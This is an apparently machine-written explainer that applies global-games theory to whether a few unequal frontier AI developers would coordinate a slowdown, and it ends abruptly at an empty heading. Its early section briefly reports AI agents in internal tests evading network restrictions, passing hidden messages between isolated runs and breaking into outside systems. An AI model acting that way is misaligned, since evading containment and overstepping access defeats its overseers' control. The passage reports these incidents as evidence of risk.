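# Global games with a few large and unequal frontier AI developers

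## The decision to slow down, and why the number of developers matters

A global game is a model of people or organisations who each decide whether to join a collective action that is worthwhile only if enough of them join. Each player learns about the true situation from a private signal, which is evidence with a small error that differs from player to player. Carlsson and van Damme introduced these games in 1993, and economists have since used them to study bank runs, corporate debt and attacks on currencies. The developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier developers, now face a similar decision. Several of them see signs that the technology may be advancing too fast, and each has to choose whether to slow down without knowing what the others will do.

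In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve frontier systems more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but left the details open. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains that slowing down is difficult because each company controls only its own pace, so one that pauses alone may give up its position without making the world any safer.

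The evidence is also hard to interpret. One worry is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, gives a hint of this, since it shows that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. But that figure measures how much researchers use the tools, not how much faster the research goes. Other evidence is at first available to only one company. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. Once OpenAI had disclosed this, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of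 its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into outside systems. Until then, each company had judged the danger partly from evidence that the other did not have.

### The benchmark: many small developers

The simplest version of the model has a very large number of developers, each too small to affect the outcome alone. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) uses this version as the starting point for a theory of currency crises, and its equations apply to developers once the terms are relabelled.

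Let θ be the required share, the share of frontier development that must slow before slowing benefits those who do it. Stronger evidence of danger lowers θ. Let t, between 0 and 1, be what a developer loses by slowing, as a fraction of the benefit from a successful joint slowdown. If the share that slows reaches θ, each developer that slowed gets 1 − t. If the share falls short, each of them gets −t. A developer that carries on gets 0 either way. So a developer should slow when it thinks the chance of success is at least t.

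Decisions to slow are strategic complements in this set-up, so slowing becomes more attractive as more of the other developers slow. This makes the game hard to predict when everyone knows θ exactly. If θ is 0 or below, a developer benefits from slowing even if it does so alone. If θ is above 1, slowing fails even if every developer joins. If θ is in between, there are two equilibria, one in which all developers slow and one in which none do, and the payoffs don't determine which occurs.

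Private signals remove the ambiguity. Suppose developer i observes xᵢ = θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is that developer's own error, drawn independently of the others' from a distribution F that is symmetric around zero, and σ sets the size of the errors. Suppose also that nobody has any prior view of θ. A developer then follows a cutoff strategy: it slows if its signal is below some value x* and carries on if the signal is above it. Two conditions determine the outcome. The first concerns critical mass. At a true required share of θ, the fraction of developers with signals below x* is F((x* − θ)/σ), and the slowdown only just succeeds at the critical required share θ*, where that fraction equals the requirement:

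F((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The second is indifference. A developer whose signal is exactly x* must find the two choices equally good, so its probability that θ lies at or below θ* must equal the cost ratio:

F((θ* − x*)/σ) = t

Because the errors are symmetric, the left-hand sides of the two equations add up to 1. Hence

θ* = 1 − t

With t = 0.4, θ* is 0.6. The developers slow together if slowing needs 60% of frontier development or less, and carry on otherwise. θ* doesn't depend on the size of the errors, but the cutoff x* does slightly. With normally distributed errors and σ = 0.1, x* is about 0.625.

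A single developer that controlled the whole frontier would have no one to coordinate with and would only have to ask whether the required share, θ, was at or below 1. Corsetti and colleagues solve this case and show that the lone player's critical value rises to 1 as its error shrinks. So if t is 0.4, small developers fail to slow down at every required share between 0.6 and 1, even though a joint slowdown would leave them all better off. Real frontier development falls somewhere between these two cases.

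### Why only one equilibrium survives

The argument starts with developers whose signals are so extreme that they can ignore what the others do. Such a developer slows down if its signal puts θ well below 0 and carries on if its signal puts θ well above 1. A developer with a slightly less extreme signal knows that its peers' signals are probably close to its own, and that some of them are probably extreme enough to settle those peers' choices. This settles its own choice, which in turn settles the choice of a developer with a slightly less extreme signal still.

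A numerical example, again with t = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and normal errors, shows how fast this works. In the first round, the only developers certain to slow are those that put the chance of θ being 0 or less at 40% or more. They are enough for success whenever θ is below about 0.14. Every developer can work this out, so more of them slow, and success extends to 0.23, then 0.31, then 0.37. Similarly, the developers certain to carry on rule out success above 0.90, then above 0.83, then above 0.78. Both bounds converge to 0.6. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) prove the equivalent result for an investment game, in which repeatedly deleting bad strategies leaves each player with a single cutoff.

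Tiny errors matter so much because a developer can be nearly sure of θ and still have no idea how its own signal compares with everyone else's. A developer whose signal is exactly at the cutoff x* expects those with lower signals to slow and those with higher signals to carry on. It has no reason to think its own signal ranks high or low, so it considers every share of developers slowing, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. In symbols, the share that slows is F((x* − θ)/σ), which equals F(ε), where ε is the developer's own error. This share is uniform between 0 and 1 because a random draw put through its own distribution function is always uniform.

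The benchmark follows quickly from the uniform belief. If all turnouts are equally likely, the chance that turnout reaches θ is 1 − θ. With precise signals, the developer at the cutoff knows θ almost exactly, so it is indifferent when 1 − θ = t. Morris and Shin call the belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to give unknown possibilities equal weight, and they point out that it spares the players much of the reasoning. A manager who assumed that all turnouts were equally likely and chose the better option would reach the equilibrium without working through the rounds of deletion.

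### From currency traders to AI developers

In the original model, a central bank has promised to hold its currency's exchange rate fixed (the peg), and traders decide whether to bet against the currency. This model corresponds to a slowdown as follows.

| Currency attack | Slowdown decision |
|---|---|
| Attack: a trader sells the currency short | A developer slows its frontier work |
| Peg: it collapses if enough traders attack | The joint slowdown pays off if enough developers join |
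| Trading limit: the largest position a trader can take | The share of frontier development that a developer controls |
| Fundamentals: a stronger economy takes a larger attack to break | Required share θ: weaker evidence of danger means that more developers must slow |
| Interest and transaction costs of the attack | Cost ratio t |

The row for fundamentals translates best, since θ is the amount of participation needed in both settings. The peg is the loosest match. A central bank gives up at a definite moment, when its reserves reach a floor, but nobody defends the present pace of AI in that way, and a slowdown by half the industry might well bring part of the benefit. The trading limit is also a loose match, because a bank can tell a trader its credit line, while a company's share of frontier development has to be estimated and can change within months. Treating the attack as a yes-or-no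 choice fits traders better than developers, who can slow some projects and not others.

The comparison in the cost row is also difficult because traders pay an interest rate set in the market, while a developer's cost depends on its debts, its contracts and what its competitors do. Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate from The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Commitments on that scale suggest that t could be large, though nobody has measured it.

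The payoffs also leave out what a developer gains by carrying on while its rivals slow down. In the model, it receives 0 whether they slow or not. A real developer might take their customers, catch up with them or pull ahead, and it would share in any safety benefits of their slowing. These gains are largest when many others slow, so they weaken the complementarity the argument depends on, and the benchmark of 1 − t is probably too optimistic for real competitors.

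### How few developers there are

Only a few companies matter. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also building models in the United States. The best available measure of their relative size is computing power, or compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The last column of the table shows each central estimate as a share of the total for the five.

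| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

These shares roughly approximate λ, the share of frontier development that one large developer controls. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The figures also combine research with serving customers, which took about equal shares at OpenAI in 2025. They are also a year old, which is long enough for the shares to change. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and SpaceXAI has since rented one of its main data centres to Anthropic.

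The choice of denominator matters even more. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of all the AI compute operating in the world, and the five companies together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and other work that a frontier slowdown would not affect, so the five-company total is closer to what θ refers to. That total omits China because the estimates so far cover only developers based in the United States, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. If frontier compute divides in the same proportion, adding the Chinese developers would lower OpenAI's share from 28% to about 25%, which is still far from negligible.

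China's own industry looks more like the crowd in the benchmark. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and even the food-delivery firm Meituan. How much they count towards the frontier depends on how far behind they are, and the estimates differ:

- On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
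- CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.
- In Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the evidence is the July release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a ranking of front-end coding.
- Alibaba and DeepSeek stood within 25 points of the top American companies on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, as UNU, the United Nations University, noted. On the usual reading of such scores, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of head-to-head comparisons.

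The rankings that show a tie are based mostly on which of two answers people prefer, and harder tests show a gap between the models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts at writing an exploit, while the American models did so 20 times on average. Overall, Chinese developers seem to be around half a year behind, with a smaller gap in some commercial uses. They are therefore close enough to affect whether a slowdown works, even though none of them has the weight of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

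### Two assumptions that fail

The benchmark assumes that no player affects the total. A very small developer can ignore its own contribution and consider only what the others will do, but OpenAI is too large to do this. On the five-company shares, if slowing became worthwhile once 25% of frontier development had slowed, OpenAI could reach that threshold alone and would have no coordination problem. If the threshold were 80%, the other four companies could not reach it without OpenAI, since together they hold only 72%. Google DeepMind would also be necessary, but the other four could just reach 80% without Anthropic. The share of development that slows also changes in jumps of 10 to 28 percentage points, so a developer at its cutoff should no longer hold the benchmark's smooth uniform belief about that share.

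It also assumes that all players are alike. But the largest of the five developers has nearly three times the compute of the smallest, their financial commitments differ, and each has seen different warning signs in its own tests. The difference in evidence matters as much as the difference in size. When players are identical, the equilibrium reached as the errors shrink does not depend on how those errors are distributed. Corsetti and colleagues found that this no longer holds once a single large speculator joins the small ones. The outcome then depends on whether the large speculator or the small ones are better informed, however small everyone's errors become.

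## Two developers, and several equal ones

In the simplest case with few players, two developers each control half of the frontier. If the required share θ is one half or less, either of them can slow alone and benefit. If θ is between one half and 1, slowing is worthwhile only if both do it. In that case, developer i loses cᵢ by slowing and gains bᵢ if the other slows too, while a developer that carries on gets 0. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) analyses this game for two investors in a joint project.

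When both developers know θ exactly, there are two equilibria, since each wants to do whatever the other does. Which one is more plausible depends on how much confidence each developer needs. Developer i is willing to slow if it puts the chance of the other slowing at cᵢ/bᵢ or more, which is its cost ratio tᵢ. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a criterion on this idea, called risk dominance. Joint slowing is risk-dominant when

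c₁/b₁ + c₂/b₂ < 1

and racing is risk-dominant when the sum is above 1. The same condition follows from what each developer would lose by leaving an equilibrium on its own. Leaving a joint slowdown costs it bᵢ − cᵢ, and slowing alone during a race costs it cᵢ. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of losses, so slowing wins if (b₁ − c₁)(b₂ − c₂) is greater than c₁c₂. Multiplying out and dividing by b₁b₂ gives the inequality above.

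Suppose the benefit is 10 for both developers and the costs are 6 and 3. The cost-to-benefit ratios add up to 0.9, so both developers slow down. If the first developer's cost rises to 8, the sum is 1.1 and they race, although slowing together would still leave them better off by 2 and 7. A developer with a low ratio can make up for one with a high ratio. The developer with a cost of 6 would not slow down alongside a copy of itself, because the sum would be 1.2. But a large gain for one developer doesn't make up for a small gain for the other. With benefits of 100 and 10 and costs of 30 and 8, the sum is again 1.1 and they race, even though the total benefit is nearly three times the total cost. In a case this close, a small subsidy to one of them could change the outcome.

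### Why the form of the errors doesn't matter for two

Global games explain why developers would follow this criterion. Suppose the two developers have private signals and cutoffs as in the benchmark, where x₁* is the first developer's cutoff and x₂* is the second's. Let d = x₂ − x₁ be the gap between their signals. The true θ cancels out, leaving only the two errors, so a developer learns nothing about d from its own signal.

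When the first developer's signal is exactly x₁*, it believes that the second will slow with probability Pr(d < x₂* − x₁*). When the second developer's signal is exactly x₂*, it believes that the first will slow with probability Pr(d > x₂* − x₁*). One of these two events must happen, so

Pr(2 slows | x₁ = x₁*) + Pr(1 slows | x₂ = x₂*) = 1

This identity determines which way the cutoffs move. With costs of 6 and 3, the first developer needs 60% confidence and the second needs 30%. If the cutoffs give the first developer exactly 60%, the second has 40%, more than it needs, so it raises its cutoff and slows on weaker evidence. This makes the first more confident, so it raises its cutoff too, and both cutoffs keep rising until they are close to θ = 1, where even a joint slowdown stops working. With costs of 8 and 3, the first developer needs 80%, which leaves the second with 20% when it needs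 30%. The second lowers its cutoff and the first follows, until both cutoffs are close to θ = 0.5 and each developer slows only when it could succeed alone. As the errors shrink, the critical required share θ* therefore approaches 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Carlsson and van Damme had already proved the general theorem in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In any game with two players, two actions and two such equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives once the errors become small enough. Morris and Shin explain that the theorem assumes little. The players may be unsure about all eight payoffs in the game, and their errors may be correlated and have different distributions. The theorem mainly requires that, before the signals arrive, the players think each action might turn out to be best whatever the other player does.

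Unequal precision is irrelevant for the same reason. Suppose the first developer's error has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second's has 0.05. The first knows θ well but can't tell what the second has seen, because the second's error is large. The second can't tell what the first has seen either, because it is unsure about θ. Both face the same gap d, with a standard deviation of about 0.051, and their beliefs at the cutoffs still sum to one.

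The theorem applies only if both developers' estimates are close to the truth. At least one of the two companies probably had a large error in its estimate before OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's search of its own transcripts in 2026.

### Several equal developers

Suppose that n developers have equal shares of the frontier and the same cost ratio t, and that k of them must slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can catch hares alone. Van Damme and Carlsson showed in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) that the solution depends on what a developer at the cutoff believes about the others.

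As in the benchmark, such a developer has no idea how its own signal ranks, and with n errors from the same distribution each rank has probability 1/n. So every number of other developers slowing, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely. The slowdown succeeds if at least k − 1 others join, and n − k + 1 of the n possible numbers meet that condition. The developers therefore slow when

t < (n − k + 1)/n

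In the original stag hunt, the players are unsure about the value of the safe option, which corresponds to t, but here they are unsure about θ. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) proves that the choice of uncertain quantity doesn't change the outcome as the errors shrink. The outcome can then depend only on the payoffs at the true state and the distribution of the errors.

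A very large number of small developers facing a required share of k/n would slow when t is below 1 − k/n. The limit for n developers is higher by 1/n because each developer that slows supplies one of the k participants needed, while a very small developer supplies practically nothing.

| Developers (n) | Must slow (k) | They slow if t is below | Limit for very many developers, same share |
|---|---|---|---|
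| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The table shows the advantage at its largest. Five developers need four participants when θ is above 0.6 and at most 0.8, so their limit is 0.40 throughout that range. With very many developers, the limit is 0.20 when θ is 0.8 but 0.39 when θ is 0.61, almost the same as with five.

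With n equal developers, the critical required share θ* is the benchmark 1 − t rounded up to the next multiple of 1/n. If t = 0.45, θ* is 0.55 for very many developers, 0.60 for five, 0.75 for four, 0.67 for three and 1 for two. Having fewer developers usually makes coordination easier, but here it is harder with three than with four. Meeting a required share of 0.7 takes all three developers in a group of three, but only three of the developers in a group of four.

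The advantage of having few developers is smaller if a partial slowdown brings part of the benefit. If the benefit is proportional to the share of developers that slow, averaging over the equally likely numbers of other developers that slow gives a limit of (n + 1)/(2n). The limit is 0.67 for three developers and 0.60 for five, and it approaches 0.50 as the number grows. Having only n developers therefore raises the limit by 1/(2n) compared with having very many.

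It also matters whether the requirement is a share or a fixed number. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, study people who don't know how many others might join a project that needs a fixed number of participants. They all join once they expect the group to be large enough. Similarly, if four developers were always enough, the limit on t would rise from 0.40 with five developers to 0.63 with eight. But a new frontier developer adds to how much development has to slow, so a share describes the AI case better.

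### How well the formula holds up

Other theories of how people choose between equilibria give different answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games* (Frankel, 2024) compares seven of them and finds that in each, players best respond to some fixed belief about the other players. The table applies three of these beliefs, plus the global-game belief and the belief behind Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance for larger groups. Each entry is the cost ratio below which the developers slow.

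| Belief about the other developers | 3 developers, 2 needed | 5 developers, 4 needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them slow | 1 | 1 |
| Each slows with probability one half | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Every number is equally likely (global game) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Each slows with probability 1 − t (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| None of them slows | 0 | 0 |

The three middle beliefs all give 0.5 for two developers, and their values stay fairly close together in these larger groups. The extreme beliefs are useful mainly as bounds. An organiser who wants a guaranteed slowdown would plan for the last row, where no positive cost ratio is low enough to ensure one.

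The global-game value has some experimental support. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, put 174 people, mostly students, into groups of four, seven or ten. Each person chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid €15 only if at least K members of the group, themselves included, chose it. For a group of seven with K = 5, the formula says to take the risk when the safe payment is below 3/7 of €15, or about €6.43. For most participants, the best response to how people actually played was close to this threshold rule. Their own beliefs were less accurate, as most were too pessimistic when a third of the others had to join and too optimistic when two-thirds or all of them had to. The paper recommends the rule only for stakes of around €15, because people are likely to avoid risk more when the stakes are higher, so the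 experiment is weak evidence about companies with billions at risk.

The formula also depends on three assumptions: small errors, equal stakes and equal weights.

"Small errors" means errors that are small compared with the uncertainty that public evidence leaves. In an investment game that Morris and Shin solve, if public evidence leaves a standard deviation of 0.1, the players' private errors must have a standard deviation below about 0.034 to guarantee a single equilibrium. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a situation in which every developer relies mainly on the same published incident report or government evaluation. Both equilibria may then be possible again, and the formula can't be used to predict which one will occur.

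Developers might try to settle the matter by telling each other what they have seen. Morris and Shin show that two players can do this honestly if neither gains from the other's participation when it stays out itself. If they do gain, each has a reason to exaggerate, so they will not be fully honest. Competing AI companies probably do gain, since a rival's slowdown could bring them customers even if they don't slow down themselves.

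The errors must also concern something that affects everyone. In a variation by van Damme and Carlsson, each player has a small, independent chance of having a private reason not to cooperate. Suppose slowing works only if all five developers do it, and each has a 2% chance of such a reason, perhaps an unusually good contract. The chance that none of the other four has one is 92%, so joint slowing is an equilibrium at cost ratios up to 0.92, far above the formula's 0.20. But racing is also an equilibrium, and the theory no longer predicts which of the two will occur.

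Equal stakes means that every developer has the same value of t. This excludes groups in which one company must keep growing to pay for its computing contracts while another can wait. For two developers, adding the ratios accounts for such differences, but there is no equally simple rule for three or more. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still remains as the errors shrink, though which outcome remains may depend on how the errors are distributed.

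The developers' signals don't need to be equally precise. Morris and Shin work through an example with three players, two of them very well informed and one less so. If two of three developers must slow, the less informed one expects the other two to act alike because their signals are nearly identical, so it never expects exactly one of them to slow. Each well-informed developer gives a probability of one half to exactly one of the other two slowing. None of the three thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two of the others will slow, but the average of their beliefs is still uniform, and the limit on t is still 0.67.

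When developers have equal weights, only the number that slow matters, not which ones. The five American developers have unequal weights: by computing power, the three largest hold nearly three-quarters of the total and the three smallest hold less than half. If slowing is worthwhile once 60% of the frontier has slowed, some groups of three are large enough and others are not, so no single number k works as the threshold.

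## Three unequal developers: when the form of the uncertainty decides

Two developers, or any number of identical ones, reach the same outcome whatever the distribution of their errors. Three developers with different weights can slow together under one distribution and race under another, even if the payoffs don't change and every error is tiny.

In both cases, a single outcome remains. Frankel and colleagues prove this for any finite number of players whose actions are strategic complements. If two equilibria survived, one with high cutoffs and one with low cutoffs, all the low cutoffs could be raised by the same amount, just far enough that none is below its high counterpart. At least one developer's raised cutoff would then equal its high one. At that signal, the developer expects no more slowing in the high equilibrium than it expected at its original low cutoff, because moving all cutoffs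 and signals together leaves the gaps between them unchanged. But its evidence of danger is weaker, and it was only just willing to slow at the low cutoff, so it can't be willing at the high one. The two equilibria must therefore be the same. The argument is exact when nobody has a prior view of θ. It also holds for smooth priors in the limit as signals become precise, because a smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range of θ that a precise signal leaves open.

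This proves that the cutoffs are unique but not where they are. Their position depends on what each developer believes about the others' signals, and therefore on the distribution of the errors. Basteck and colleagues showed that nothing else about the uncertainty matters, including how close the true state is to the extremes at which a developer ignores the others. For a given error distribution, almost every game has a unique selection, and this also applies when the uncertain quantity is the critical mass, as θ is here. Their paper also lists the types of game in which the distribution never matters. The list includes two-action games with identical players but not two-action games with three unequal players.

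### Testing an outcome with a random order

A test called sequential obedience identifies the outcomes that errors can produce. It comes from Morris, Oyama and Takahashi's *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (2020), which asks what someone who controls the players' information can get them to do. Imagine an organiser who approaches the developers one at a time in a random order and asks each to slow. A developer knows the odds of every order but not its own place. It assumes that the developers before it have agreed and that those after it will carry on. A joint slowdown passes the strict test if the organiser can choose odds at which every developer i strictly prefers to agree:

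Pr(i and the developers before it reach the required share) > tᵢ

A fixed order would fail whenever no developer can succeed alone, because the first one would expect a loss. In contract theory, an organiser can solve this by "divide and conquer", paying the first person enough to join even if no one else does and paying later ones less. A random order spreads the risk of being early across all the developers, which may make payments unnecessary.

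Reverse sequential obedience is the corresponding test for the developers that don't slow down in a given outcome. Everyone starts by slowing, and these developers drop out in a random order. Each assumes that those before it have dropped out and that all the others are still slowing. The outcome passes the strict test if the odds of the possible orders can be set so that each of these developers strictly prefers to drop out. A joint slowdown passes automatically because every developer slows down. Racing needs to pass only this reverse test because no developer slows down.

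Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) prove in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* that some error distribution selects an outcome exactly when the outcome passes both strict tests. A developer at its cutoff has the same beliefs about the others as if the developers had joined in a random order, with those with the strongest evidence relative to their cutoffs going first. The developers still decide simultaneously, and the order represents how their evidence ranks.

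The proof also shows how to construct errors from an order. One draws an order using odds that pass the test, gives the earliest developer the lowest error and later ones higher errors, and adds a little independent noise. A developer at the cutoff then expects exactly the developers before it in the order to slow. These errors are usually correlated, but Morris and colleagues note that a single outcome survives even when errors are correlated.

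### A leader that needs one of two followers

Suppose a leader has a weight of 0.5, two followers have 0.25 each, and slowing is worthwhile once 0.75 of the frontier has slowed. The followers can't reach 0.75 without the leader, which makes it a veto player, and the leader needs one of them. The leader's cost ratio is t_L and each follower's is t_F. If everyone knew θ, there would be two equilibria, one in which all three slow and one in which none does. It wouldn't be an equilibrium for only the leader and one follower to slow, because the other follower would rather join a successful slowdown than stay out.

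The leader's place in the order determines who can count on success. In this table, the followers come in random order.

| Leader's place | Chance that the leader has a follower before it | Chance that a given follower has the leader before it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1/2 |
| Last | 1 | 0 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the leader comes first and second. The leader agrees to slow if 1 − p₁ > t_L, and the followers agree if p₁ + p₂/2 > t_F. Putting the leader last is never useful, since moving it up to second place leaves its own chance of success unchanged and raises the followers'. The leader is therefore either first or second, and a follower's chance of success is (1 + p₁)/2. The organiser wants p₁ as high as the leader will accept, which is just under 1 − t_L. The followers then agree if

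t_L/2 + t_F < 1

Under this condition, at least one error distribution selects joint slowing.

For racing, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that the leader drops out first, second and last. The leader would still succeed by slowing unless it is last, so it drops out willingly if q₁ + q₂ < t_L. A follower would still succeed if the leader has not yet left, so it drops out willingly if q₃ + q₂/2 < t_F. Moving the leader from second place to first makes no difference to the leader and makes the followers more willing to leave, so q₂ should be zero. The conditions become q₁ < t_L and 1 − q₁ < t_F, and some value of q₁ meets both whenever t_L + t_F > 1. If instead

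t_L + t_F < 1

racing fails the test and every error distribution selects joint slowing.

With equal cost ratios, the developers therefore slow when the ratio is below 0.50 and race when it is above 0.67, whatever the errors. Between those values, the outcome depends on the errors. Suppose that every ratio is 0.6. If the leader joins first 35% of the time and second 65% of the time, joining succeeds with probability 0.65 for the leader and 0.675 for each follower. Both are above 0.6, so joint slowing passes. But if the leader drops out first 55% of the time and last 45% of the time, staying in would succeed with probability 0.55 for the leader and 0.45 for each follower. Both are below 0.6, so racing passes too.

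### What a potential adds

A potential assigns a score to each possible group of slowing developers. When a developer joins or leaves the group, the score changes by exactly the amount that developer gains or loses. Developers that follow their own interests therefore raise the same score, and the group with the highest score is the natural prediction. According to *Implementation via Information Design*, the condition for a potential to exist is that the sum of the developers' gains does not depend on the order in which they switch.

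Developers with equal weights meet this condition even if their costs differ. If k of n must slow, then in any order n − k + 1 developers join at or after the point of success. The potential is highest for joint slowing when

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ < n − k + 1

so the rule of adding cost ratios works for any number of developers with equal weights. If four of five must slow, for example, developers with ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 slow together, because the sum is 1.9 and the limit is 2. When everyone must slow, the limit on the sum is 1, a rule that Basteck and colleagues derive for joint projects in which the smallest contribution determines the result. Unequal costs alone therefore don't make the outcome depend on the errors.

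The leader and its followers have no such potential. The gains add up to 2 − t_L − 2t_F if the leader joins first or second, but only to 1 − t_L − 2t_F if it joins last, because the second follower then joins without the leader.

A strict monotone potential is a looser kind of score. It can multiply each developer's gains by a different positive number. For joint slowing, it can also understate, but not overstate, what a developer gains by joining, and the full group must score strictly higher than any other group. The score below doubles the leader's gains and leaves the followers' gains unchanged.

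| Developers that slow | Score | Score if t_L = 0.5 and t_F = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One follower | −t_F | −0.4 |
| Both followers | −2t_F | −0.8 |
| Leader alone | −2t_L | −1.0 |
| Leader and one follower | 1 − 2t_L − t_F | −0.4 |
| All three | 2 − 2t_L − 2t_F | 0.2 |

The score understates a gain only when the leader joins a single follower. The score then rises by 1 − 2t_L, while the leader's doubled gain is 2 − 2t_L. The outcome in which all three slow has the highest score exactly when t_L + t_F is below 1, the same condition as before. This illustrates the other main theorem of Morris and colleagues, that an outcome is selected under every error distribution exactly when it maximises a strict monotone potential.

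Such an outcome also withstands doubts about things other than θ. Suppose there is a small chance that some developer has an overriding private reason to carry on, and that the developers' beliefs about this may be correlated in any way. Oyama and Takahashi prove in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited* that an equilibrium with almost certain joint slowing still exists if and only if joint slowing maximises a monotone potential. A bound in Oyama's *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (2023) quantifies this protection. If both cost ratios are 0.4 and the chance of such a reason is 1%, there is an equilibrium in which all three slow with a probability of at least 97%. With ratios of 0.45, the guarantee falls to 94.5%, and it disappears as the ratios approach 0.5. The bound guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, so the developers might still end up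 in another one.

### Which errors help the slowdown

The leader needs only one follower to slow, so it is more confident when the followers' signals tend to differ. If it expects either both to slow or neither, having two followers is no better than having one.

Suppose first that all errors are independent and that the leader is much better informed than the followers. At its cutoff, the leader knows θ almost exactly by the followers' standards. Let q be the probability that a given follower slows at that θ. The followers' errors are independent, so the leader expects at least one of them to slow with probability 1 − (1 − q)². A follower at its own cutoff expects the leader to slow with probability 1 − q, because any two developers' beliefs about each other at their cutoffs add up to one. The followers are willing to slow if 1 − q > t_F. Setting 1 − q just above t_F gives the leader the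 most confidence it can have while they remain willing, and it slows if

t_L + t_F² < 1

With equal ratios, the limit is 0.618.

Now suppose that the leader is much worse informed than the followers. Compared with the leader's own error, the gap between the followers' signals is negligible, so the leader expects them to act as one. If it believes that they will slow with probability a, each follower at its cutoff believes that the leader will slow with probability 1 − a. Slowing requires a > t_L and 1 − a > t_F, and some value of a satisfies both if

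t_L + t_F < 1

This is the condition for two developers, and the limit is 0.50 when the ratios are equal. No error distribution is less favourable to slowing, because all of them select slowing when the sum is below 1. If all three developers have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the limit is about 0.58.

Independent errors can't raise the limit above 0.618. The leader is more likely to be ahead of both followers in the order if its own error makes the danger look greater, and behind both if its error makes the danger look smaller. This link can only raise the probability that the leader is ahead of both and would slow alone. Each follower needs the leader ahead of it with a probability above t_F, so the leader must be ahead of both with a probability above t_F².

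Reaching 0.67 requires the errors to be correlated in an unusual way. This happens, for example, when the leader is very well informed and the two followers always err by the same amount in opposite directions. If each follower slows with probability q at the leader's cutoff, and q is at most one half, they never both slow there. The probability that at least one slows is then 2q, compared with 2q − q² for independent errors. The leader needs 2q > t_L and the followers need 1 − q > t_F, which together give the most favourable condition, t_L/2 + t_F < 1.

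Real developers seem unlikely to err in this way. Two followers that use similar safety tests are more likely to miss the same warning signs. If their errors were identical, even a very well-informed leader would expect them to act as one, and the limit would be 0.50 again. The part of the range between 0.62 and 0.67 therefore probably matters little in practice.

Even when developers have equal weight, the outcome can also depend on the errors if each developer cares more about one rival than the other. Morris and colleagues analyse three players arranged in a circle. Suppose each developer gains 2 if only the rival on its left also slows, 5 if only the rival on its right does, and 10 if both do. If slowing costs each developer less than 4, all three slow whatever the errors, and if it costs more than 5, none does. Between 4 and 5, the outcome depends on the errors. The errors are most favourable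 to slowing when the developer second in the order always has the rival it cares about more ahead of it.

### Compared with three equal developers

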